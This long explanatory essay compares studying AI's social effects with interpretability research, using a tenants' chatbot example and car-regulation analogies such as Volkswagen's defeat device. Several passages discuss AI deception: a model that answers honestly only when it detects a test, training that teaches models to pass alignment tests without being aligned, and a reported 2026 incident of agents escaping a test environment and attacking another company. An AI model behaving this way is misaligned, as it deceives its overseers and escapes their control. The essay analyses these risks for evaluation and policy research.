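# Studying AI's effects on society or its internal mechanisms: two ways to assess AI systems

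## What are the two ways of assessing an AI system?

Researchers assess AI systems in two main ways. In a societal interaction study, they examine how people and institutions use a system and how that use affects them. In an internal mechanism study, they examine the computations inside the system that produce its outputs. Most researchers who do this work call it interpretability. A large body of research fits neither category because it consists of laboratory behaviour tests, in which researchers give a system inputs they choose and score the outputs, without involving real users or looking inside the system. Researchers now use all three approaches to study language models, the programs behind chatbots.

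### What a language model is

A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible next word in a passage is. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023), a survey of more than 250 studies, describes the steps. Software first splits the passage into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. "This is preposterous!" might become six tokens, three of them for "preposterous". The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, usually between 10 and 100. Each layer combines information across the lists, so "bank" gets different numbers near "river" than near "loan". After the last layer, the model converts the result into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. To write an answer, software picks one token, adds it to the passage and runs the computation again.

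The arithmetic in those layers depends on parameters, the numbers that training fixes. Large models have billions or trillions of them, and nobody knows how to choose good values by hand. As Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains, developers start with random values and have the model predict the next word in real text trillions of times. After each attempt, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the right word slightly more likely. Many developers then train the model further on sample answers and on people's preferences between answers. The finished parameters are the same whether a user asks for a poem or for help with a tax form, but the activations, the numbers the model computes at its intermediate steps, change with each input.

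A chatbot usually combines a model with standing instructions, filters that block some inputs or outputs, and often a connection to tools such as web search. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "harness" for the code that surrounds the model and controls how it runs. An assessor who tests the model alone has therefore tested only part of the product.

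A researcher who has a record of every parameter in a model, and every activation for one question, can establish what the model computed by redoing the arithmetic. The researcher still can't tell from the record why the model gave that answer and not another, or predict its answer to a new question without running the model. Quanta Magazine compares such a record to a perfect map of a person's brain with an electrode on every neuron, and adds that the numbers still "don't add up to an explanation". An explanation would have to be much shorter than the computation and describe it in terms a person recognises, such as that certain activations track who is speaking and a later step uses them. The numbers don't come with such labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the reason: "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." A model's functions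 also don't divide neatly among its parts. Researchers have switched off one component of a model and watched others take over its function.

What an assessor can examine depends on the access they are given. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, classify access by what it allows. With black-box access, an assessor can only send inputs and see outputs. That is enough to run a set of test questions or to try by hand to provoke bad answers. With white-box access, the assessor can also read and change the parameters and activations, which most studies of internal mechanisms require. Grey-box access covers partial cases, such as seeing the probabilities behind each chosen word. Casper and colleagues add "outside-the-box" access, meaning documents, training data and details of how a company built and deployed the system. Records of what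 real users typed are a separate kind of data, which neither black-box nor white-box access includes.

The phrase "black box" can be confusing here because people also use it for any system whose workings nobody understands. The two senses are independent. A researcher with full white-box access to a language model is still working with a black box in the looser sense.

### Four things an assessor can study

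In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind divide evaluation into three layers: capability, human interaction and systemic impact. They illustrate the layers with misinformation. A capability test can show how often a system produces false statements. Whether people believe those statements depends on who uses the system and in what setting, so researchers have to study users. Studying individual users can't show whether the falsehoods erode trust in shared media, because that depends on things like whether there are institutions that check facts.

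The capability layer covers both a system's outputs and its technical components. Splitting it into those two parts gives four levels of study. An invented example shows how the question changes from level to level. A housing charity puts a chatbot on its website to advise tenants, and a tenant writes that her landlord has kept her deposit.

| What the assessor studies | What the assessor works from | A question about the tenants' chatbot |
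|---|---|---|
| The computation inside | Parameters and activations | Does the model use the date of the tenancy agreement in reaching its answer, or does it respond to the tenant's confident tone? |
| Outputs in a laboratory behaviour test | Answers to questions the assessor wrote | In 300 invented disputes, how often does the advice match a housing lawyer's? |
| Exchanges with real users | Conversations, interviews, experiments with tenants | Do tenants supply the facts that the advice depends on, and what do they do after reading it? |
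| Effects on groups and institutions | Court records, statistics, comparisons between cities | Do more tenants in the city recover their deposits, and what happens to the advice centre down the road? |

The answers can differ. The lawyer who wrote the 300 disputes will have included a date in every one, but a real tenant may leave it out, so the model may do worse in use than on the test. Every tenant might get sound advice and send the landlord a good letter, yet the small claims court might then face long delays because it receives ten times its usual number of cases. Or the model might score well on the invented disputes because the lawyer happened to write longer descriptions of the cases that tenants should win. These findings can all be true because they are about different things.

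Societal interaction studies cover exchanges with users and effects on groups and institutions, while internal mechanism studies cover the computation. The boundaries are blurry, and Weidinger and colleagues say the same of the layers in their own scheme. When a company hires people to try to break a chatbot, for example, the results measure what the system can be made to do, and the testers' experience shows how hard a malicious user would have to work. The scheme does not rank the layers by importance, and researchers can work on all of them at once. The team collected the published safety evaluations it knew of, up to October 2023, and most were at the capability layer.

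### Why laboratory tests belong to neither camp

A laboratory behaviour test resembles a societal interaction study in that the assessor watches what the system does, and an internal mechanism study in that the system is examined away from the people it will serve. Chang and Bergen survey studies that treat a model as a function from input text to probabilities over output text, in "controlled settings". They explicitly leave internal representations and the implications for society to separate literatures.

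Other writers place laboratory tests of a model's outputs on one side or the other, but they disagree about which. Barez and colleagues contrast mechanistic evidence with "behavioural evaluation", which puts laboratory tests among the studies of behaviour. Weidinger and colleagues put tests of outputs in the same layer as model architectures and training data, which makes them technical work that comes before the study of people. Quanta Magazine likens observing a model's responses to prompts to behavioural psychology and likens examining the model's internals to neuroscience, a comparison that leaves out users.

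The distinction matters because a conclusion about laboratory tests may not apply to studies of social effects, or the reverse. Barez and colleagues define behavioural evaluation as measuring outputs on held-out inputs, meaning inputs kept back from training, and one of their complaints is that test questions leak into the training data. That is a fair complaint about laboratory tests, but it doesn't apply to a count of evictions. Another of their points, that two models can give identical answers by different computations, applies to both kinds of assessment, because users also see only the answers. The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. A company reports that its model passed a professional exam, and readers take the score as evidence that the model helps the profession's clients, although no client took part.

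### Where the behavioural programme came from

The call to study AI from the outside, as a subject in its own right, began with a conversation in October 2017 between Iyad Rahwan and Manuel Cebrian of the MIT Media Lab, who were looking for a way to describe their own research. Rahwan knew the animal behaviourist Iain Couzin and wondered why only computer scientists studied algorithms, as he recalled in Quanta Magazine's *The Anthropologist of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The conversation led to *Machine behaviour* (2019), a *Nature* article by Rahwan, Cebrian and 21 colleagues, including biologists and economists. They observed that the people who study AI systems are mostly the people who build them, and that builders check whether a system meets its target, such as a given accuracy in recognising faces. They wanted scientists to observe machines more the way ethologists observe animals.

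The framework comes from the ethologist Nikolaas Tinbergen, who held that a full account of an animal's behaviour covers its mechanism, development, function and evolution. The same four categories can be applied to a program that trades shares. Its mechanism is whatever triggers a sale, perhaps a simple rule. Its development is how it came to trade that way, for instance by learning from the market's response to its past trades. Its function is the profit it brings the firm, which leads rivals to copy it. Its evolution is the older designs and programming habits that its makers built on.

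Mechanism is on that list, and Rahwan and colleagues say that studying it will take continued work on interpretability. In their article they call for knowledge of both mechanism and behaviour, but the programme has often sounded more one-sided in public. Rahwan told Quanta Magazine that the observable characteristics of these agents matter most. In *AI researchers want to study AI the same way social scientists study humans*, the journalist Karen Hao reported the group's argument that there is no need to penetrate the black boxes to understand and control their effect on people's lives.

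Rahwan and colleagues argue that nobody can fully understand an animal's behaviour without studying the context in which it occurs, and that the same holds for algorithms and the social environments in which they operate. They therefore distinguish studies of single machines, of many machines together, and of machines mixed with people. The larger scales matter because trading programs reacting to one another, for example, can cause sudden crashes in financial markets. A news site that ranks stories to hold readers' attention may narrow what those readers see. Rahwan said in the interview that engineers do test behaviour, but in controlled settings and over short periods, and that long-run behaviour appears only after release.

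The group also qualified its comparison of machines with animals. People remain responsible for the harm their machines do, just as an owner is responsible when a dog bites a passer-by. Machines may behave in ways unlike anything alive, so the group warned against attributing animal or human traits to them. Scientists can also take an AI system apart and alter it far more thoroughly than they can most living things.

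### Machine psychology and after

As chatbots spread, part of this programme turned to psychology experiments, and *Machine Psychology* (Hagendorff, 2023) proposed treating language models as participants. On Hagendorff's account, Rahwan and colleagues had needed methods from ethology because most of the machines they had in mind could not be studied through language, but a language model can answer a questionnaire. Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz, for example, gave the model GPT-3 a series of classic reasoning problems. In one, people read about a politically engaged woman named Linda and often judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. GPT-3 made errors much like those people make.

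Hagendorff calls machine psychology behaviourist because researchers relate prompts to responses without examining the network's internal structure. Unlike the makers of most benchmarks (standard sets of scored test questions), they are not mainly trying to improve a model's performance. But they largely leave out the environment that Rahwan and colleagues insisted on in 2019, which meant the markets, roads and readers among which a machine operates. Hagendorff uses "social environment" to mean the training text and human feedback that shaped the model. Machine psychology in this form tests behaviour in the laboratory, so its findings describe how a model behaves under those conditions.

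More recent proposals separate the two. The November 2026 draft of *AI Behavioral Science (2025)* treats assessing AI's behaviour as one theme and people's interaction with AI, including its effects on wages and politics, as another. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, call for better laboratory work on AI agents, systems that take sequences of actions towards a goal. Two negotiating agents can win the same discount, one by persuasion and one by threats, and a test that records only the discount will rate them equally. The researchers want tests that vary the agent's surroundings and identify its strategy, and they present this as a complement to interpretability.

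### From image models to language models

Internal mechanism studies have a longer and more scattered history. Barez and colleagues trace it back to the 1980s, but much of the present style of work took shape on networks that classify images. In 2014 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus visualized what the parts of one such network responded to, and found edges in the early layers and more complex patterns deeper in. Chris Olah and colleagues argued in 2020 that researchers could trace how these parts combine. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) describes how detectors for lines and curves feed into detectors for whole objects, an assembly that researchers call a circuit. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) notes that much of this would have been familiar to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who studied the visual system of animals. Meanwhile, mostly between 2016 and 2019, language researchers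 tested whether they could read grammatical categories or sentence length from a network's activations. The search for circuits then moved to language models, where researchers look for parts that represent language instead of edges and textures. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) lists parts of speech, named entities and relations of meaning as examples. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues described induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. By mid-2024 researchers could extract millions of features, patterns of activations that they take to represent single concepts, from models with billions of parameters.

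## Why do researchers disagree about which should come first?

People who want researchers to study AI from the outside may be making any of three claims, and they often treat an argument for one as if it proved the others. The priority claim is that societal interaction studies deserve more money and attention than they get now, perhaps more than interpretability. The sufficiency claim is that someone who has seen enough of a system's behaviour can justifiably trust it without knowing how it works inside. The object claim is that the effects researchers need to assess, such as lost wages or a court that can't keep up, arise from how people and institutions use AI, so nobody will find them by studying the model.

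The housing charity with a chatbot for tenants could accept one of these claims and reject the others. It might spend its research budget on following tenants, because nobody else is doing so, and still doubt that a year of good advice proves the model is sound. Or it might trust the chatbot after enough correct answers, but get those answers from a laboratory behaviour test that involves no tenants. The object claim is a problem for anyone who studies only the model, because neither the model's parameters nor its answers to 300 invented disputes would reveal delays at the small claims court. Someone who accepts the object claim still needs another reason to think court delays are more urgent than a problem such as a model that deceives its users.

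### Shen's case for testing from the outside

*Trust in AI* (Shen, 2022) gives the most explicit defence of sufficiency. Max Shen, of the biotechnology company Genentech, treats an AI system as a tool, and formally as a function that always gives the same output for the same input. If a program uses random numbers, Shen counts the seed that generates them as part of the input. One influential framework for trust between people covers ability, predictability, benevolence and integrity. Shen drops benevolence and integrity because a function has no intentions, which leaves the question of how the system will behave.

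He then requires users to state what they trust the system to do. A "trust contract" specifies the inputs the system will meet, the tasks that measure its behaviour on them, and a rule that marks the result as success or failure. The charity's contract might cover the questions tenants really send, compare the advice with a housing lawyer's, and count 95 per cent agreement as success. Trustworthiness is then a probability:

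P(the model succeeds on the contract | evidence about its behaviour)

Shen calls a piece of evidence, together with the conclusion it supports, a behaviour certificate. The evidence can be a test score or a finding from interpretability. For example, if researchers discover that an image classifier relies on spoons to recognise chocolate sauce, they can conclude that it will probably miss sauce without a spoon. In Shen's scheme, internal findings therefore matter for trust only because of what they imply about behaviour.

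His "ladder" ranks the access a person has to a model.

| Level | What the person can do | What they can find out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, because they don't know the model exists | Nothing |
| 1 | Run it in a limited way | Examples of inputs and outputs |
| 2 | Run it at will | How it performs on any task and any data |
| 3 | Run it at will and see how it works | What it has learned and how it makes decisions |

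Being able to run a model on any task or data is enough to assess its trustworthiness. Level 2 allows this, and level 3 adds only insight into the model's workings, so interpretability isn't necessary.

Shen's subtitle also says that interpretability is insufficient and black-box interaction is necessary. He argues for this claim less strictly, limiting it in the text to "many real problems". He accepts that reading a simple model with a simple contract may be enough. For complex models, he notes that programmers test code they have already read, and that medicine requires trials of drugs that ought to work in theory. He also cites results in logic showing that nobody can answer certain questions about some programs' behaviour without running them.

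The proof is sound, but an assessor who can run a model on any input still can't run it on every input. A prompt of only 20 tokens, from a vocabulary of 50,000, can take about 10^94 forms. Assessors have to sample, and a sample is informative about inputs like those in it. Shen recognises this and distinguishes estimation, where the assessor can draw on the inputs named in the contract, from inference, where the assessor must reason from substitutes. Before launch, the charity can only infer. It will always arrive at some probability, since Shen's definition requires only a judgement on the available evidence. But the proof doesn't address whether that evidence could ever justify a high probability, which is what the charity wants to know.

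Shen is more favorable to interpretability than his title suggests. He grants that it helps when data are scarce or users can't yet say precisely what they want, and that it is especially good at exposing flaws. But an explanation of a model can be wrong, so the user has to trust the explanation as well as the model. He also cites research in which people relied more on transparent models even when those models performed worse.

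Shen's argument supports little beyond the sufficiency claim. Laboratory behaviour tests also use Level 2 access, so the argument gives no reason to prioritise studies of real users. It also fits poorly with the object claim, because Shen's tasks must be computable from the model's behaviour, and the length of a court's queue can't be computed from a chatbot's answers. He sets aside cases in which one person or company uses an AI system on another, although he calls them common and especially important. He observes that nations can trust that each other's nuclear weapons work without trusting each other to use them well.

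Nick Chater and Simon Myers defend a more modest version in an article for Warwick Business School. People can't inspect one another's brains, and the reasons they give for their own choices are often stories made up afterwards. They manage by questioning each other, checking for consistency and seeing how the other person responds to a challenge. Chater and Myers want people to question AI systems this way throughout their use. They concede that a capable system could pass every such check while deceiving its questioners, and that internal mechanisms matter a great deal for safety. Behaviour is therefore a good enough basis for everyday reliance on a system that isn't trying to mislead anyone, but users still have to find out whether a system is deceptive.

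### Large models as social technologies

The fullest argument for the object claim is in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025), a *Science* article by a political scientist, a psychologist, a statistician and a sociologist. The article describes a large model as a statistical summary of an enormous body of human-made text and images, which people can query and rearrange. Societies already depend on devices such as prices, bureaucratic categories and election results to compress what many people know into something usable. A buyer, for example, needs to know a product's price but not how it was made. All of these devices lose information, sometimes with disastrous results. Before the financial crisis of 2008, central banks had reduced the economy to a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market.

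Farrell and colleagues place large models in this family rather than with people and animals, which perceive a changing world, revise their beliefs and set themselves new goals. On their account, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing with thousands of earlier job applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers. They conclude that the pressing questions are who gains and who loses, whether culture becomes more uniform, and what institutions might temper the effects, as libel law and peer review did for print. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a similar position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which likens AI to electricity and the internet and objects to treating it as "akin to a separate species".

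Farrell and colleagues recognise that what models are and where their effects arise are separate questions, since steam power changed culture without being a cultural technology. The object claim depends only on where the effects arise. A ruthless human manager is an agent in every sense, but his effect on wages depends on labour law, unions and rival employers.

In March 2025 Farrell and colleagues wrote that language models were no more like intelligent agents than library card catalogues were. That premise has become harder to defend. Millar (2026) recounts in *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* that OpenAI admitted in July 2026 that its agents had coordinated to break out of a secure test environment and launched a sustained cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. Farrell and colleagues could reply that such an agent is still a statistical model of text, inside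 a harness that carries out its commands. But OpenAI had meant the agents to complete tasks inside the environment, so an account of harm that covers only what people do with a model's output leaves out this attack.

Two of the four, Farrell and Shalizi, developed the argument further in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that applies it to bureaucracy. They call any simplified summary of a complex reality a "coarse-graining", and ask what information each one discards and who benefits. In nineteenth-century Chicago, traders sorted grain into broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect it. The owners of grain elevators, who bought from farmers, could then mix good grain with worse until the batch just qualified for a higher-priced grade. Farmers felt robbed but had trouble explaining how the system cheated them.

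A language model that summarises public comments for a government agency could have a similar effect. Training for good average performance means accepting worse performance in rare situations, so the model will tend to pick up common themes and miss the one comment about a problem nobody had thought of. How much this matters depends on what the agency does with the summary, which studying the model alone can't show. Yet Farrell and Shalizi predict the harm by reasoning about how such models work, and they admit that the model's opacity makes the harm harder to repair. Officials who can't tell what a model filters out will struggle to make up for it. Their essay supports a qualified object claim, that the effects occur outside the model but are partly caused by how it works.

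The sociologist Alondra Nelson argues in *Field Theory* (2026) that opacity has social causes, because companies choose to release systems that nobody fully understands and profit when outsiders can't examine them. This fairly describes training data, internal test results and records of use, which a company could open to inspection. But some opacity would remain even after full disclosure, because seeing the numbers inside a model isn't enough to explain its answers.

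Nelson is more persuasive about timing. If social scientists wait until AI systems are fully entrenched, they will only be able to document the consequences. This argument for studying social effects first assumes that society has a limited period in which to influence how institutions adopt the technology, a premise that isn't part of the object claim.

### The case for watching and reacting

Another argument for priority does not depend on a theory of what a model is. In *Regulating What We Do Not Understand*, a chartered engineer who signs as prof serious (2026) objects to rules based on guesses about future harm. Such rules can become fixed before anyone understands the scale or mechanism of a problem, and they can prevent the experiments that would reduce the uncertainty. Engineers may design systems around a rule, and undoing those designs can be harder than repealing the rule. Established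 companies may even welcome restrictions that keep rivals out. Regulators who feel they have acted can also lose sight of undramatic problems that already exist.

The alternative is an observatory that would have access to data on how people use a technology, collect reports of incidents and near misses, hear from those affected, and employ people who can interpret the evidence. It would also need direct contact with bodies that can quickly order changes to a system or restrict particular uses. Others reach a similar conclusion by comparing AI with cars.

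The essay supports the claim that studying AI's effects should come first, though it argues against premature regulation, not against interpretability. An observatory could hire interpretability researchers, and might need them to understand the mechanism behind a harm. The essay doesn't support the claim that studying effects is sufficient, because prof serious recommends close observation where understanding is incomplete.

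The plan works best for harms that people notice quickly and can reverse. If the tenants' chatbot gives the wrong deadline for a claim, somebody will complain, and the charity can correct it within days. The plan works less well for gradual changes, such as a million cover letters growing more alike, because nobody reports them. Other harms may be too large to learn from afterwards. The provision for near misses and test evidence partly addresses this, since it would let the observatory act before anyone is harmed, as long as smaller failures precede the serious ones.

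Political institutions may also act too slowly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares their encounter with AI to the hobbits' attempt to rouse Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. If Amodei is right, the promise to act fast is the weakest part of the plan, although slow institutions would also have trouble writing good rules in advance.

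### Opacity as a source of risk

*The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, makes the best-known case for studying internal mechanisms first. It traces many of AI's risks to the fact that training, not a programmer, determines how a model works. As a result, developers can't predict or rule out actions they never intended. They also can't block every jailbreak, a trick that gets a model past its safeguards, because they can find jailbreaks only by trial. Lenders can't use a model for mortgage decisions where the law requires an explanation.

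His remedy was a check-up like a medical scan, which would reveal tendencies to deceive or seek power as well as more ordinary weaknesses. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. In one exercise, a team planted a flaw in a model and several other teams found it, some using interpretability tools. He set 2027 as Anthropic's target for when "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". He also bet that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years.

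Amodei feared that this would be too late, since he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. In September 2026, Millar reports, he called for AI capabilities to improve more slowly, partly because AI could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it. Some interpretability researchers have narrowed their aims. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes one team's move to "a more pragmatic vision".

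Amodei's argument doesn't rank interpretability above the study of society. He calls interpretability arguably more important than the constant stream of new models, and he describes a race between understanding models and building them. A government could accept his whole argument and also fund more sociologists. He also opposes any early legal requirement to run interpretability scans, because nobody could yet say what the law should specify. He and prof serious hold similar views on that point.

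Amodei does contradict the other side on whether studying a model's behavior is enough. In a footnote, he acknowledges that developers look for deceit by interacting with models, but he compares this to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The answer may be informative, but it isn't reliable.

A small calculation makes the point exact. Imagine two models for the tenants' chatbot. One always gives honest advice. The other gives honest advice whenever it detects a test, and otherwise steers tenants towards a paid service. In the test their answers are identical. Bayes' rule for updating on evidence gives:

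odds of the deceptive model after the test = odds before × P(answers | deceptive) / P(answers | honest)

The fraction equals 1, so the odds don't change. If the charity initially thought there was a one in a hundred chance that it had the deceptive model, it should think the same after 300 or 3,000 good answers.

This defeats the sufficiency claim only if the model can tell tests from real use, an ability called evaluation awareness, and is disposed to behave differently when it can. An assessor with level 2 access on Shen's ladder can also address this objection by running the model on copies of real conversations, which the model may have no way of recognising as a test. This works well for a chatbot that answers single questions, but much less well for an agent that works for days among live computer systems, because the assessor would have to fake the whole setting.

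Training makes the difficulty worse. Companies report how their models score on tests of alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developers intend. But in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) warns that it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to score well without being aligned. She adds that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, attributes the problem to the measurements being part of the same ecosystem as the models.

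Amodei wants interpretability to serve as an independent check, like exam questions that a student never sees beforehand. He therefore warns developers against training their models to produce good scans, which would destroy the scans' value. Internal evidence can be spoiled in much the same way as behavioural evidence, and it stays independent only while developers avoid training on it.

One of his predictions now weakens his own case. In 2025 he knew of no solid real-world evidence that models deceive people or seek power, which he attributed to the difficulty of catching a model "red-handed". He thought interpretability was the most likely source of such evidence. But by Cotra's account, a wave of incidents in 2026, along with faster AI progress, persuaded some of the industry's leaders to favour slowing down. The incidents included an attack on another company's computers, which is evidence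 from behaviour rather than from a model's internals. Observed behaviour can therefore be enough to justify distrust, but it is much harder for good behaviour to justify trust in a system that might be acting strategically. Shen finds the same imbalance in interpretability, which he considers better at exposing a model's flaws than at certifying that it will perform well.

### Learning from failure

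In *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schliesser accepts that the important effects are social and argues that opacity makes them harder to manage. In Schliesser's definition, a process has "Humphreys opacity" when the person responsible for it can't survey the steps from input to output in time to use the knowledge. Large organisations have always had this problem, and they employ auditors and specialists to manage it. When they use language models for steps that somebody could once follow, nobody can follow those steps any more. They then redesign the rest of the process around the model, and the staff who know how to handle breakdowns may also lose their skills.

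Schliesser is mainly concerned with what happens after something goes wrong. When an aircraft crashes, investigators can consult its flight recorders and may reassemble the wreckage to reconstruct the cause. Schliesser's teacher George Smith, a specialist in turbine failures, held that being unable to rule out a factor could be reason enough to guard against it in future. With a language model, investigators can often establish that its output contributed to a disaster, but they may not be able to establish which instructions or internal states produced that output, so society learns less from the failure. An observatory of the kind prof serious proposes could count incidents accurately, but its staff might still not know what to change.

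The philosopher Kenny Easwaran commented that relying on a language model resembles relying on a human expert, whose reasoning is also hidden. Schliesser agreed that the opacity is of the same kind. Another commenter, D. S. Battistoli, replied that a ruler can at least send an auditor to ask officials what they did, while no auditor can trace how a language model produced its output. This difference is smaller than it seems if Chater and Myers are right about how often people invent their reasons.

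Schliesser's argument is stronger on internal states than on instructions. The harness around a model can record every prompt, every document the model retrieved and the random seed. If Shen is right that the system is a function, investigators with that record can reproduce the failure, which nobody can do with a human official or a crashed aircraft. If a tenant lost her deposit because the chatbot gave her the wrong deadline, the charity could replay the conversation without the sentence in which she guessed at the date. If the error disappeared, the charity would know that her guess had triggered it, without knowing anything about the model's internals. The test wouldn't explain why her guess affected the answer, or which other tenants were at risk from the same weakness. To learn that, investigators would need either many more trials or some understanding of the mechanism, and both would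 require the company to have kept that version of the model and to let them run it.

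## Does the comparison with regulating cars hold?

People who think society can control AI by watching its effects often point to cars. The public and the police judge a car by its speed, crashes and exhaust. Legislators can set a speed limit, and police officers can enforce it, without knowing how an engine burns fuel. American road deaths fell from about 24 per 100 million miles driven in 1921 to about 1.3 in 2023. Better hospitals account for part of the fall, but voters and officials also helped bring it about, and very few of them could have explained how an engine works.

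Rules about what a machine does can also remain useful after its design changes. In 1970 the US Congress ordered carmakers to cut several exhaust pollutants by about 90 per cent, which no car on sale could do. The companies had to find their own method, and from 1975 most of them fitted catalytic converters. A law requiring a better carburettor would not apply to an electric car. Language models change faster than engines, so a limit on the harm they cause might still be useful after a rule about their internal design had gone out of date.

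This argument has more than one source. David Weinberger, a writer long affiliated with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, made an early version of it for algorithms in *Don't Make AI Artificially Stupid in the Name of Transparency* (2018), an op-ed for *Wired*. Quartz reported that he wanted the public to debate what a system should aim for and what it may sacrifice, such as whether a self-driving car should favour speed or safety. People can decide that without expert knowledge of the neural network, and companies can then build systems that follow the decision. Quartz named Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, as another who had abandoned interpretability.

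By 2023 politicians and executives were making similar comparisons for newer systems. Senator Richard Blumenthal listed the safety of airlines, cars and drugs and added that "AI safety is no different" (quoted in *Beyond Benchmarks*, Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025). Arthur Mensch of the French company Mistral AI likened a language model to an engine when he objected to European plans to regulate the models themselves. "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage," he said in a statement that the programmer Willison (2023) reproduced on his blog.

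In *A Plea for Inexplicability*, Weinberger (2023) calls interpretability a potentially powerful weapon against bias, and he doesn't conclude that researchers should stop studying AI systems' internal mechanisms. He adds that assessors can detect some kinds of bias without interpretability, by changing one fact about a person and checking whether the system's result changes.

### What car regulators do

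The officer with the radar gun is only one part of car regulation. Before a car goes on sale in the United States, it has to meet federal standards for its brakes, lights, seat belts and fuel tank. Manufacturers certify their own cars, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) buys some and checks them. European governments approve each type of car before it can be sold.

Some of the standards require crash tests, which *A Conceptual Framework for Ethical Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems* (2024) describes. Researchers put a dummy in the car, drive the car into a barrier by remote control, and study the camera footage and the readings from sensors in the car and the dummy. A dummy can cost from $100,000 to $1 million, so nobody stages a crash at every speed and angle. Engineers have to infer from each test what would happen in many crashes they haven't staged.

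Drivers need a licence and must obey traffic rules, which police enforce. After a crash, officers write a report, and since 1975 NHTSA has used such records to keep a register of every fatal crash on American public roads. Owners can also send complaints to the agency. If these suggest a defect, its investigators can demand company documents and examine parts, and the manufacturer may have to recall the cars.

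For decades the United States relied much more on policing drivers' conduct than on regulating car design. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) recall in *Unsafe at any AUC* that the car industry used to explain crashes as isolated cases of human recklessness, which drivers, traffic police and road builders should deal with. In 1965 the campaigner Ralph Nader argued in *Unsafe at Any Speed* that manufacturers shared responsibility with the rest of society. Congress created federal safety standards the following year. Engineers had found, for example, that a crash could drive a rigid steering column into the driver's chest, and the new rules required columns that gave way. Legislators still didn't need to understand combustion to set such standards, but somebody had to understand how cars injured people.

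The older habit of blaming drivers hasn't disappeared. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, a former senior safety adviser to NHTSA complains that supporters of self-driving cars often claim human drivers cause 94 per cent of accidents. NHTSA had said only that the driver's error was the last event in the chain leading to those crashes. Poor lighting or a badly designed junction might have come earlier.

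### Volkswagen's two sets of emissions

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which damage people's lungs and can't be measured by a police officer's eye. Regulators used to test new cars for these gases mainly in laboratories, running each car on rollers through a published schedule of speeds. Volkswagen's diesels passed these tests. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, then paid engineers at West Virginia University to measure diesel cars on American roads. The council expected clean results and hoped to use them to argue for stricter controls in Europe.

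The engineers connected a portable analyser to each car's exhaust pipe and drove through cities and up hills. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and another 5 to 20 times. A BMW mostly stayed within the limit.

They published these figures in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and recalled cars for a software update that didn't solve the problem. California's regulator kept testing, and it and the federal Environmental Protection Agency threatened not to approve the next year's diesels. In September 2015 the company admitted that its software recognised the official test and weakened the emission controls at other times. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

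Computer scientists at Ruhr University Bochum, the University of California, San Diego and elsewhere later extracted the code and worked out how it operated. As the car moved, the program compared the distance covered over time with stored curves that matched official test schedules. Once a journey departed from all the curves, the program switched to the dirtier setting. The researchers then wrote a tool that could search engine software for the same trick without anyone driving the cars. They ran it on hundreds of versions of the software and found the trick in many of them.

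The Volkswagen affair strongly supports checking a product in real use, because the laboratory test had failed. Europe has since added road measurements to its approval process. But drivers and police had seen these cars on the road for years without noticing anything wrong. Finding the problem required an instrument, a numerical limit and engineers who didn't need Volkswagen's permission, because anyone could hire or borrow a car. An outsider can question a chatbot just as freely but can't see what its real users typed.

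For sixteen months Volkswagen could blame its fraud on a technical fault, because either could explain the high emissions measured on the road. American law forbids "defeat devices", design features that disable emission controls in normal driving, so the legal case depended on what the software did as well as on the emissions.

### Toyota's runaway cars

In August 2009 a Lexus, made by Toyota, sped out of control near San Diego and crashed, killing four people. A floor mat had trapped the accelerator pedal. Toyota recalled millions of cars over floor mats and then over sticking pedals, but some drivers reported surges that neither problem seemed to explain. People suspected the electronic throttle, in which software reads the pedal's position and controls the air supply to the engine.

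Complaints couldn't show whether the electronics were at fault. In most of the crashes for which NHTSA could read the car's data recorder, the driver hadn't braked, which suggested they had pressed the wrong pedal. At Congress's request, the agency brought in NASA engineers, who spent ten months examining the circuits and more than 280,000 lines of code. They reported in February 2011 that they had found no electronic fault that could cause the large throttle openings drivers described, but warned that this didn't prove none existed.

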